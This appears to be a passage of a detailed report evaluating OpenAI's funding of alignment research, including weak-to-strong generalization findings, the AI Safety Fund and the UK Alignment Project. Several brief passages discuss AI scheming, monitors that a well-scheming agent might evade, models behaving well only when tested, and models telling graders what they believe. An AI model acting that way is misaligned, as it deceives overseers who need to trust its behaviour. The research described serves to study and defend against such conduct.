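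Suppose a weak teacher model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a student model learns from those labels. The easy pattern is plain language, such as the word "dreadful", and the hard pattern is sarcasm, which the teacher doesn't recognise. The teacher still correctly labels a sarcastic review that also contains "dreadful". From many such reviews, the student can learn to recognise sarcasm even in reviews without any plain criticism. Reviews that are only sarcastic teach it very little, because the teacher's labels for them are close to guesses. If 500 of 10,000 reviews contain both patterns, the student has about 500 useful examples of sarcasm.

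Shin and colleagues tested this on 19 datasets, using a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with 8 billion. They estimated which examples contained both patterns and varied the share of those examples in the training data from none to all. As the share rose, the strong model generally improved, from sometimes doing worse than the weak model to sometimes approaching the ceiling. Because the researchers had relied on estimates, they repeated the test on artificial data where they knew which examples had both patterns. In that test, the largest gains came on examples with only the hard pattern, as their explanation predicts.

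If this is right, people can guide a superhuman model on matters they don't understand only when enough cases also include something they can judge. For instance, human reviewers might teach a model about a subtle kind of software flaw if it sometimes causes a visible crash. If the flaw never has visible symptoms, more of their labels would not help much.

The student's size may also be enough to produce the effect. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied simple two-layer networks. The first layer computes random features of the input and stays fixed, while training adjusts only how the second layer combines them. The student had many more features than the teacher and could outperform it despite learning only from its labels. Neither network had any pre-training, so Medvedev and colleagues attribute the effect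 to the student's larger size. They also prove that the improvement has limits. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun extend the theory to a small network that learns its own features.

In language models, though, size alone doesn't seem to be enough for a model to outperform a weaker teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points during pre-training. Only the later versions outperformed their weak teachers, and the change was abrupt enough for the researchers to call it a phase transition.

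This is compatible with the results for simple networks, which show that the effect can occur without pre-training under certain conditions. It also supports OpenAI's original view that weak labels bring out abilities a model already has. The method might therefore work for a superhuman model that already had a good internal concept of, say, safe code. It would be much less promising if people had to teach the model that concept through their labels.

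Theorists were still working on the effect in late 2026. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026) studies the same kind of simple network that Medvedev and colleagues had used.

### When more weak labels stop helping

The theory also suggests why a student may never reach the ceiling. Yao and colleagues study a simplified model in which training moves the student's parameters towards an ideal setting. Let *r* be the distance between the two. Once the student is close enough to the ideal for the theory to apply, they prove that

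push towards the ideal ≥ μ*r*² − φ*r*

Here μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in the right direction, and φ bounds how much the teacher's errors distort that pull. The right-hand side is positive only when *r* is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 2 and φ is 0.2, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.1. More labels from the same teacher don't change this distance, but a teacher with a φ of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.05.

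The student also has to start close enough to the ideal direction. In a model with very many parameters, a random starting point has almost no correlation with the ideal, and training can't separate the useful signal from the noise. Pre-training solves this by first moving the student much closer. The proof by Yao and colleagues is very cautious about how close the student must be. In their three worked examples, it covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the ideal direction, while their simulations succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees.

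*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses a teacher whose labels are hardly better than random guesses. Depending on the conditions, a student trained on those labels either learns the task or does no better than guessing. Very poor supervision can therefore be enough, but a developer would need to know which case applied.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about existing methods. They treat a large model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas, and alignment as getting the model to use the right ones. The weak teacher's examples show roughly which concept people want, but they also contain the teacher's mistakes.

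The direct method, which OpenAI used, trains the student on the teacher's labels. In this framework the student learns some of the teacher's mistakes along with the concept. A method called label refinement tries to avoid that by showing the student examples from the teacher and asking it to write new labels of its own. The student then trains on the new labels. This works only as well as the student can infer what the examples are meant to show:

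share of new labels that use concept *k* = Σ *q*(*k′*) × P(*k* | *k′*)

The sum runs over all concepts *k′*. Here *q*(*k′*) is how often people want concept *k′*, and P(*k* | *k′*) is the chance that the student infers *k* when people wanted *k′*. Suppose people always want a polite persona, but the student infers a rude one from the examples 10% of the time. A tenth of the new labels will then be rude, and collecting more labels in the same way won't reduce that share.

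Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, both methods leave errors that no amount of data can remove. They also show that a better method exists in principle. It first identifies the separate concepts in the large model, then uses the teacher's examples only to decide which of those concepts people want.

They tried all three approaches on a small task, in which GPT-4o mini had to learn a persona from weaker models. Direct training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. For the third approach, the researchers sorted the large model's own outputs into groups, picked the group closest to the teacher's examples and trained the model on that group. The model learned the persona and stayed accurate. But a persona is fairly easy to separate from other outputs, and Somerstep and colleagues warn that the method may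 be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Their proofs depend on assumptions that real models satisfy only roughly, so they don't show that weak-to-strong training must fail. The work since 2023 supports OpenAI's finding that a student can outperform its teacher. It gives much less reason to expect the student to avoid mistakes its teacher makes consistently, and those are the mistakes that matter most if people share a blind spot about a superhuman model's behaviour.

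### Interpretability

The Fast Grant to the University of Oxford for Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research is the clearest example of an interpretability project in the program. The university named Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt as his supervisors and Ani Calinescu, of its computer science department, as another team member. Its announcement came at the start of the project and reports no findings.

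Research outside the programme suggests that interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization may be closely connected. A language model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in this space. If truth has such a direction, they can estimate whether a model represents a statement as true by measuring how far its internal state lies along that direction. The "AI lie detector" that OpenAI asked for in its grant call might work this way.

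Yao and colleagues found that models that represented concepts more clearly as directions also tended to learn better from weak teachers. This could mean that a weak teacher's labels help mainly by pointing the student to a direction it already has. But this is only a correlation, and both properties develop during pre-training, so neither necessarily causes the other. A project like Venhoff's could help by examining what changes inside a model when it learns from flawed labels.

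### Training on imperfect labels

Yu Meng's project at Virginia concerned flawed labels directly. Clayton announced it before the work began, so her article reports no results either.

Flawed labels are harder to learn from when the mistakes are shared than when they are random. Suppose five people label each comment on a website as abusive or acceptable, and each independently makes a mistake 20% of the time. If the website uses the majority's label, it will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five miss the same kind of veiled insult, adding more people who also miss it won't help. The theory of weak-to-strong generalization also suggests that shared errors are much harder to remove than random ones.

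Sun and colleagues' paper, which the programme helped fund, provides some early evidence on another of Meng's questions, how training data from people compares with data from AI models. When people had labelled each step of the solutions, an evaluator that judged both the steps and the final answer did better than one that judged only one of them. When the step labels were generated automatically, judging both brought no significant improvement. Sun and colleagues suggest that the automatic labels already came from checking final answers, so adding the final answers gave the evaluator little new information.

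Sun and colleagues also found that training on solutions from a more capable model doesn't always give better results. A 34-billion-parameter model got 35.4% of the test problems right when trained on solutions from ChatGPT, and 25.6% when trained on solutions from GPT-4. The GPT-4 solutions came from an early version that OpenAI had not yet trained to be a helpful assistant, and Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to their lower quality. The ChatGPT collection also included easier school problems, so the difference may not be due to solution quality alone. The result still suggests that how solutions are explained can matter as much as how capable their writer is, which is encouraging for human supervisors.

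### How much credit OpenAI can take

The grant probably didn't pay for most of the work in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, which came out in March 2024, the same month OpenAI had promised to answer applicants. The grant may have paid for revisions or for later research by the same team.

If the first version of the paper already thanked the programme, OpenAI had told at least one team about its grant roughly on schedule. But researchers often add a funder when they revise a paper, so the acknowledgement is weak evidence that OpenAI met its deadline.

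Some of the work also had other funders. Sun and colleagues credit a Microsoft research programme and the Fast Grants equally, and individual authors thank Google, the National Science Foundation and a nonprofit called Convergent Research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* acknowledges separate funding for nine authors, and lists a Superalignment grant for only one of them, identified by the initials RS. OpenAI's contribution to that paper was probably small, and the paper's subject is only loosely related to the technical alignment work that the grant call described.

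OpenAI's published research may have done more for the field than its grants. Sun and colleagues designed their study partly in response to the weak-to-strong paper, and used human-labelled solutions that OpenAI had released and OpenAI's program for marking answers. Shin and colleagues also built on the weak-to-strong paper, with funding from two American government agencies and a Wisconsin research foundation. Yao and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, describe a "surge of research" after it. Much of this work would probably have happened without the Fast Grants.

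EleutherAI, one of the grantees, replicated OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment with open models. This helped other researchers test OpenAI's idea, because they can't retrain or inspect GPT-4 as they can an open model. Shin and colleagues used EleutherAI's set-up and 19 of its datasets. It is unclear whether any of EleutherAI's grant paid for the replication.

The best-documented recipients had some experience in alignment. Sun and colleagues were close to publishing when they applied. Venhoff already had his own research agenda, and Torr described the award as adding to his group's existing work on AI safety. Meng may be closer to the kind of newcomer OpenAI had in mind, since his project applies general questions about training to superhuman systems. The grants could still have helped people already in the field, since a doctoral student may drop an unusual idea if nobody will fund it.

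It is too early to judge whether the grants kept people in alignment research permanently, because a two-year project could run well into 2026. Judging that requires knowing what grantees work on after their funding ends. Papers from the grant period aren't enough, because a researcher might write one alignment paper and then return to an earlier subject.

The two papers also don't show whether OpenAI used the research it had paid for. Its staff could have learned about the results from the quarterly emails or the shared Slack workspace without citing them. The influence of *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* would be especially hard to trace, because in 2023 OpenAI had published its own work on evaluators that judge each step of a solution. If it later used similar evaluators on harder problems, it could have developed that approach without its grantees.

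## Contributions to funds run by others: the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

OpenAI chose the winners of the Superalignment Fast Grants itself. It has also put money into two research funds where others choose the recipients: the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023, and the Alignment Project, a British government fund that OpenAI joined in February 2026.

OpenAI makes fewer promises when it pays into funds like these, because it only has to hand over the money. The fund's managers have to pick good projects, pay the researchers and publish the results, so OpenAI hasn't broken a promise if they drop a planned round of grants. The money may also take longer to reach researchers, since it can sit in the fund for a year or more.

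### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the fund. All four companies contributed, as did the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two American foundations, according to Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). Together they committed over $10 million.

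Meridian Prime, an organisation connected with the Meridian Institute, administered the fund. The institute was a nonprofit consultancy that had worked mostly on subjects such as climate, food and public health. The plan from the start was to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies, so the fund was never entirely independent of its donors.

OpenAI's charity paid Meridian Prime $1 million in cash in 2024, its largest grant of that year. The donors pledged a joint total, so OpenAI has no separate pledge to compare this with. If the eight donors had split $10 million equally, each would have owed $1.25 million. The payment could have been most or all of OpenAI's contribution, though the company may also have paid directly.

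The fund took more than a year to open to all applicants. Meridian had expected to call for proposals within a few months of the launch, but the first round, in April 2024, went only to researchers the fund had approached. They were to develop new ways to test the capabilities and risks of advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* includes Meridian's promise to name the researchers on the fund's website that July and to publish their results there. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists no news items from that July, though the names may have appeared on the fund's separate website.

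The AI Safety Fund issued its open calls in November and December 2024. Its request for proposals (*RFP*, 2024) on cybersecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project. Its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, a subject on which OpenAI had invited proposals a year earlier, offered up to $500,000. Projects could last up to a year.

According to both calls, the fund is independent of its donors, and researchers who criticise the donors can still win grants. The calls list eight criteria, including a realistic timetable, a plan for getting feedback from other researchers, and open access to the results. Applicants could also read the conflict-of-interest policy and a template of the grant agreement. OpenAI had told Fast Grants applicants much less about how it would judge them.

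Every project had to concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, in versions that companies had already deployed. This requirement suited research that tests products, including the donors' own, but excluded most of the theoretical work that followed OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, because that work deals with small artificial networks. Even if the donors had no say over individual winners, the fund's scope favoured research that companies selling frontier models could use fairly directly.

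### What the second round paid for

In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed 11 recipients and their project titles. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of over $450,000 each. That is more than twice the likely average Fast Grant, and OpenAI's $1 million would cover about two such projects.

Two of the grants, to Morgan State University in Baltimore and a company called Nemesys Insights, are for studies of how much AI improves people's performance at security tasks. In its call, the fund asked researchers running these "uplift studies" to recruit people with relevant backgrounds and compare those who have an AI model with those who have only other help, such as ordinary tools, internet access or an expert coach.

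The choice of comparison group can greatly change the measured uplift from a model. Suppose 10% of participants working alone break into a test system, 25% do so with internet access, and 30% do so with internet access and a model. Without the internet-only group, a study would put the model's uplift at 20 percentage points, even though the model added only five beyond internet access. Testing a model on its own can't measure uplift, because the scores don't show what an attacker could have done without it.

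Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, received a grant to build "black box scheming monitors" for AI agents. A model schemes when it pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. A black-box monitor looks only at what the agent writes and does, not at its internal computations, so outsiders can work on one without special access from a company. But an agent that schemes well may leave little evidence in its visible behaviour.

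With the one-year limit on projects, most of the 11 should finish by about the end of 2026.

### Meridian's closure

Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it was shutting down after 28 years. It was in a financial crisis, which it blamed on a decline in new work and the funding climate for American nonprofits. It laid off most of its staff and planned to finish closing by the end of September, transferring projects to other organisations where it could.

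This came after the January deadlines for cybersecurity and agent proposals to the AI Safety Fund, but before the fund had announced its second group of winners. OpenAI had already paid Meridian, so a disorderly closure could have put money from several donors at risk. The Forum took over management of the fund, and the grants went ahead.

The takeover kept the fund going but made it somewhat less independent, because four of its donors had founded the organisation that now managed it. Meridian may have done much of the reviewing before the handover, and the Forum reports that the winners were chosen through a "rigorous review process". But a researcher planning to criticise OpenAI would have less reason to trust the fund's 2024 assurance now that an industry body runs it.

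In late August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed only two rounds of grants from the AI Safety Fund. It planned to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent obstacles in safety and security research. The fund had not closed, but there was no sign of a new general call for proposals.

### OpenAI joins the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Its early backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and Schmidt Sciences (2025), a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy. Eric Schmidt has therefore helped to fund all three programmes compared here.

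OpenAI announced its $7.5 million contribution on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). The British government published the fund's new total of £27 million the next day, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's share, about £5.6 million, was nearly half of the £12 million that new donors added.

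The timing supports OpenAI's statement that its money did not affect the selection. Applications had closed five months earlier, and the institute had planned to make its decisions by mid-November. OpenAI might still have seen a list of likely winners before it decided to contribute, but it joined too late to affect the call for applications or who applied.

If the 60 winners shared £27 million equally, each would get £450,000. OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 of them, so without it the institute might have funded 48. OpenAI's contribution could account for slightly more than 12, because some of the fund's support may not be cash. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that contributed to the fund, reported that Amazon would provide up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

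A donor to a shared fund can still attach conditions. Canada's institute, for example, gave its money specifically for Canadian research. OpenAI announced no such restriction.

### From 800 applications to 60 projects

The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The selection had two stages:

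1. The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the ability of the team. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight.
2. Shortlisted applicants worked with the institute's staff on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60.

The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for the first stage, from the application deadline to the shortlist. At 15 minutes each, reading 800 applications once would take 200 hours, or a full week for five people. That pace allows little more care than the Fast Grants' schedule did. Unlike Fast Grants applicants, however, those shortlisted then had four weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute before submitting a full proposal.

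This arrangement spares the roughly 700 applicants from writing a long proposal. It also helps researchers from other fields, who may have a useful method but not know which alignment problems it fits. But the sponsors work for the institute running the competition, so applicants have a strong reason to adopt their sponsor's view of what matters. The institute's preferences can therefore shape the research much as a company's might.

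About 7% of applicants to the Alignment Project succeeded, compared with under 2% for the Fast Grants. The Alignment Project had about three and a half times as much money and less than a third as many applicants, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that its standards were lower.

The institute pays most grants monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. The charity paid the University of Virginia's whole $200,000 Fast Grant within a year. Payment in arrears protects the donors if a project stalls, but it is harder on a small organisation that has to cover salaries before it gets the money. It also means much of the £27 million awarded in February 2026 will probably not reach researchers by the end of the year.

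OpenAI's own payment is not yet on public record. If the charity made it in 2026, it should appear on a tax return that OpenAI, judging by past returns, will sign in November 2027. That return might list the recipient as Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps to administer the grant. If the company made the payment, there will be no return to check.

### Three of the funded projects

The call covered two problems set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The three projects the institute chose to describe are much more varied than those two problems suggest.

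LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero also plans to train the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue goals, as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive. A further component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model learns "this site claims X" rather than X.

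The design depends on the written exchange accurately showing how the system reached its answer. If the two components could pass information without people noticing, reading the text would give false reassurance.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues on rules and incentives for AI systems. They are applying methods that economists use to get good behaviour from people whose motives they can't observe, such as designing an auction in which bidders do best by being honest. A developer can also decide what an AI system remembers, which has no human equivalent, so the group treats "memory design" as a possible tool for control. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. If the model forgets each test, the company can repeat the same situation many times with small changes, and the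 model can't use earlier rounds to work out which cases are tests.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a different way of training models. Standard training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. This is roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction until it stops in a valley, and it is hard to predict which valley. Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and continues to move. Under suitable conditions, physicists can calculate how much time it will spend in each region. This gives a known probability distribution over the models that training might produce.

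This could matter for alignment because several models can fit the same training data and behave very differently afterwards. For example, one might learn to give true answers while another learns to give answers its graders believe. If the second is simpler, ordinary training may tend to find it. Silverstein and Ganguli want to see whether their method can steer training towards more complex but better aligned solutions. They first have to show that it works on models of a meaningful size.

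All three are long-term projects that don't depend on OpenAI's models or on weak-to-strong training, its favoured approach. They fit OpenAI's stated aim of funding ideas outside any one company's plans.

### The second round that didn't open

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, still gave that timing in March. By mid-August the institute had changed the notice to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

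The institute gave no reason in the notice, but the money may have run out. According to the same page, the whole £27 million was awarded in the first round. In February the government had presented that sum as the total available through the fund, with another round to follow. OpenAI's contribution may have made the first round larger without helping to pay for a second. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had offered its money only for "the current round", but the institute did unless it opens a comparable round later.

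### Comparison with the Fast Grants

| | Superalignment Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of recipients | Apparently none | Yes, for the second round | Yes |
| Who chose | OpenAI, with no reviewers named | The fund's managers | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Largest disruption | OpenAI dissolved the team behind the grants | The administrator closed | The planned second round did not open |
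| Support besides cash | Slack workspace and office hours with OpenAI staff | — | Computing and API credits, and advice from the institute's staff |
| OpenAI's share of the money | Probably about half | At least $1 million of over $10 million | About a fifth |

The clearest advantage of the shared funds is that anyone can look up the 60 Alignment Project winners or the 11 in the AI Safety Fund's second round and follow their work. A fund with several donors has to account to all of them for its spending, and publishing a list is an easy way to do that. But OpenAI could have published a list of its own grants too.

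Shared funds were not much more stable than OpenAI's own grants. Meridian's collapse was more drastic than the end of the Superalignment team, which was one group inside a rich company. The AI Safety Fund survived because the Forum had a reason to rescue it and the staff to do so. Payments continued in both cases, but the relationships around the grants were more fragile. The Alignment Project has an advantage there so far, because advising outside researchers is part of the institute's normal work, while OpenAI's staff had to fit it around their own research.

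Although OpenAI does not choose the Alignment Project's grant winners, it is connected to the project through Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor whom the UK AI Security Institute lists among the advisers guiding the project's research focus. Kolter is also a director of OpenAI's charity and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, according to the 2024 return. He was advising the project by July 2025, well before OpenAI contributed, and the institute's account of the selection describes no role for the advisers. Bengio is another adviser, and his nonprofit won a grant. Neither case is evidence of favouritism. The field is small enough that the best-qualified advisers often work for possible donors or recipients, which makes it more important for a fund to explain who stepped aside from which decisions.

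The companies could also gain influence through the institute itself. Besides giving grants, it tests advanced AI systems and informs policymakers about their risks, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are helping to fund a programme run by a public body that may have to criticise their models. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the donations came "amid questions over digital sovereignty", a concern about how far Britain depends on foreign technology companies. The conflict is limited because the donations pay for outside research and not for the institute's tests, but it would become more serious if the institute came to rely on the same companies to renew the fund.

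### Distance or access

The best argument for shared funds is that they leave researchers freer to do work that might embarrass the donor. Suppose a researcher finds that one of OpenAI's models behaves well in safety tests and badly elsewhere. If she depends on OpenAI for her next grant, she has a reason to soften the finding or choose another subject, even if nobody at the company would ask her to. She has much less reason to do so if her grant comes from the Alignment Project.

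But she may be unable to find out why the model behaves that way. She might need versions saved during training, details of the training data, or a conversation with the people who built it, which only OpenAI can provide. A company that runs its own grants can offer this access along with the money. Direct grants can also be quicker. The AI Safety Fund announced its second group of winners over ten months after the application deadlines, while OpenAI had planned to answer Fast Grants applicants within four weeks.

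Whether a shared fund is the better choice therefore depends on the project. It suits Bergemann and Morris and theorists studying small networks, who need little from an AI company. Someone studying how a particular commercial model came to deceive its users needs the company's cooperation, but this is also the kind of research where independence matters most.

OpenAI could help such researchers by paying cash into a fund it doesn't control and agreeing in advance to give the winners whatever access their projects require, on the same terms for critics and admirers. The Alignment Project already offers grantees API credits and advice from government researchers, who have priority access to leading models. But some projects need deeper access than credits provide, and OpenAI's announcement of the $7.5 million did not offer it.

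## OpenAI's newer grants and fellowships, 2025–2026

OpenAI kept running its own programmes while contributing to funds run by others. Since late 2025 it has offered grants for research on mental health, $2 million for research on children, and a fellowship for outside safety researchers. In November 2026 it agreed to let four outside groups examine parts of its internal safety work.

### Mental health grants

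On 1 December 2025 OpenAI invited proposals on AI and mental health, with grants of $5,000 to $100,000 "totaling up to $2 million", though it could award much less. OpenAI (2025) told applicants that OpenAI Group PBC, the business, funds and runs the programme, so the grants won't appear on the charity's tax returns. Recipients may spend the money on indirect costs, which implies that OpenAI pays the grants in cash, since a university can't pay its overheads with API credits.

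OpenAI suggested collecting the slang that people use for distress in languages with little online text, because a chatbot's safeguards may miss it. It also suggested asking therapists how they already use AI, and drafting guidelines for how a chatbot should speak to someone who is grieving. OpenAI wanted results that could inform its own safety work and the wider field.

Applicants had 18 days to apply, and OpenAI received more than 1,000 proposals. By 28 January 2026 it had notified the winners and was "actively exploring" ways to expand the programme, but it did not publish the winners' names or number. If it awarded the full $2 million, an average grant of $100,000 would mean 20 winners, or under 2% of proposals, and an average of $50,000 would mean 40 winners, or about 4%. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI paid or for what until recipients announce their awards or acknowledge the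 funding in papers.

Some scientists who study developmental psychology and AI called the programme "grantwashing" in an article carried by UC Riverside (2025). They meant that a company under scrutiny for harm commits a small sum to research that can't succeed because the company withholds the information researchers need. OpenAI had announced the grants a week after its lawyers argued that it was not to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.

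The critics compared the grants with those of the US National Institute of Mental Health, whose median research project grant in 2024 was $642,918. OpenAI's largest grant is less than a sixth of that, and its whole $2 million would fund about three grants of that median size. A small team can assemble a collection of slang for $50,000. Small grants are a bigger problem for a study of whether chatbots worsen vulnerable people's mental health, which would need many participants, access to patients, and staff who could step in if someone was at risk.

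Their complaint about data is harder to answer. Only OpenAI has full records of how people use ChatGPT, and its researchers have reportedly developed ways to identify users who may be in distress. To learn whether long late-night conversations come before a crisis or follow one, for example, outside researchers could ask a few hundred volunteers for their chat histories, but people in serious trouble are probably among the least likely to volunteer. A secure system for studying anonymised records would help more than a larger grant, but OpenAI's call for proposals does not mention one.

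### Research on children, and biodefence

In November 2026, at the Paris Peace Forum, OpenAI signed a charter on safer AI for children and pledged a second, separate $2 million to a group of researchers connected with the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. The money is meant to pay for tools that measure AI's risks and benefits for children. OpenAI did not say when it would pay or whether the money would come from the company or the Foundation.

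The charter protects researchers' control and the publication of unwelcome findings more strongly than anything in the mental health call. Its publication rule keeps a sponsor from withholding results, a problem researchers can't solve just by being honest. Suppose ten teams study whether chatbots disturb children's sleep, and three find that they do. If a sponsor could withhold those three studies, the other seven would give parents a false picture, even though each was sound.

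Those rules protect researchers' conclusions but don't provide better evidence. Like the mental health researchers, these researchers may need usage records that only the companies have. By early December, the pledge was less than a month old, too recent for any results.

OpenAI may also have an open call for biodefence research, but Kindora's listing is weak evidence of its terms and gives no evidence that OpenAI has awarded any money.

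### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, support for computing, and mentors from OpenAI's staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research.

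OpenAI (2026) gave priority to safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, "scalable mitigations", privacy-preserving safety methods, the oversight of AI agents, and severe kinds of misuse, and was especially interested in empirical work. The list was not exhaustive, but it included neither interpretability nor weak-to-strong generalization, both of which the 2023 Fast Grants had favoured. The Fast Grants call was mainly about future models more capable than people, while most of the 2026 subjects apply equally to products already on sale.

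OpenAI's announcement does not include the amounts. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits. Particle.news is an aggregator, so these figures are less certain than the dates. The computing figure is plausible because Constellation offers about the same amount to empirical researchers on its Astra fellowship. Astra's stipend is $8,400 a month, about half what OpenAI reportedly pays.

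At those rates, a fellow would receive about $81,000 in stipend and $71,000 in credits. The total is close to the $150,000 that OpenAI offered graduate students in 2024, but it covers less than half as much time.

| | Superalignment Fellowship, 2024 | Safety Fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to | Graduate students | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners |
| Length | One year | 21 weeks |
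| Stipend | $75,000 | About $81,000 (reported) |
| Research support | $75,000 for computing and other costs | About $71,000 in computing credits (reported) |
| Help from OpenAI's staff | Shared Slack workspace and planned office hours | Mentors |
| Expected result | Public results at the end | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Further funding | A second year, if the first went well | — |

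The new terms suit someone who already has a project in mind. A stipend of nearly $17,000 a month might persuade an experienced engineer to take leave from a job, which the 2024 stipend of $6,250 a month probably would not. But 21 weeks is a short time to learn a field and produce a paper. In 2024, a student whose first idea failed after three months had nine months left to try another, whereas a fellow in 2026 would have less than two.

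Credits are also a less flexible form of research support. OpenAI wrote that fellows would get API credits "and other resources as appropriate", so some may be able to rent computers for work on open models. Fellows don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can test how a released model behaves but can't examine the training that made it behave that way. The mentors may know about that training, but they may not be free to discuss it.

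Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. That gave it almost 12 weeks to decide, compared with four for the Fast Grants. Successful applicants would then have seven weeks to prepare. OpenAI said it would prioritize research ability, technical judgement and execution over credentials, and it required references.

There appears to be no public list of the fellows, so it is unclear how many there are or what they are studying. If the programme began on time, the fellows were a little over halfway through it by early December 2026. OpenAI doesn't expect their work until February.

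### The timing, and the teams that closed

OpenAI posted the fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m. on 6 April. Hours earlier, *The New Yorker* had published Farrow and Marantz's investigation, which reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and stopped listing safety among its most significant activities on its Form 990. When the journalists asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative asked what they meant by the term and added, "That's not, like, a thing."

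Farrow himself pointed out the timing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). When that article appeared, OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims. OpenAI can't have designed the fellowship in response to the published story, because arranging a host, dates and an application form takes more than a few hours. But reporters normally ask a company for comment well before they publish, so OpenAI could have chosen the day of the announcement with the story in mind.

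The more serious criticism is that a fellowship can't replace an internal team. The Next Web wrote that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety questions at a distance but doesn't restore what OpenAI had closed. Even excellent fellows have no authority to delay a release, and without internal access they can't check a model before it is finished.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. It disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had also shut down Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the team had not been disbanded, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI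 split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities.

OpenAI could defend that arrangement on the same grounds as its 2024 reorganisation, but the timing was awkward for the fellows. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI merged safety back into research in July and that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left. OpenAI was due to notify the fellows that month, and they would depend on its staff for mentoring. The Fast Grants had a similar problem when OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team three months after applications closed.

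### Letting evaluators inside

In November 2026 OpenAI began offering some outsiders the internal access that its fellows lack. These "embedded" assessors work inside the company and check its safety claims against its models and records. The arrangement isn't a grant programme, and at least one of the groups involved is taking no payment.

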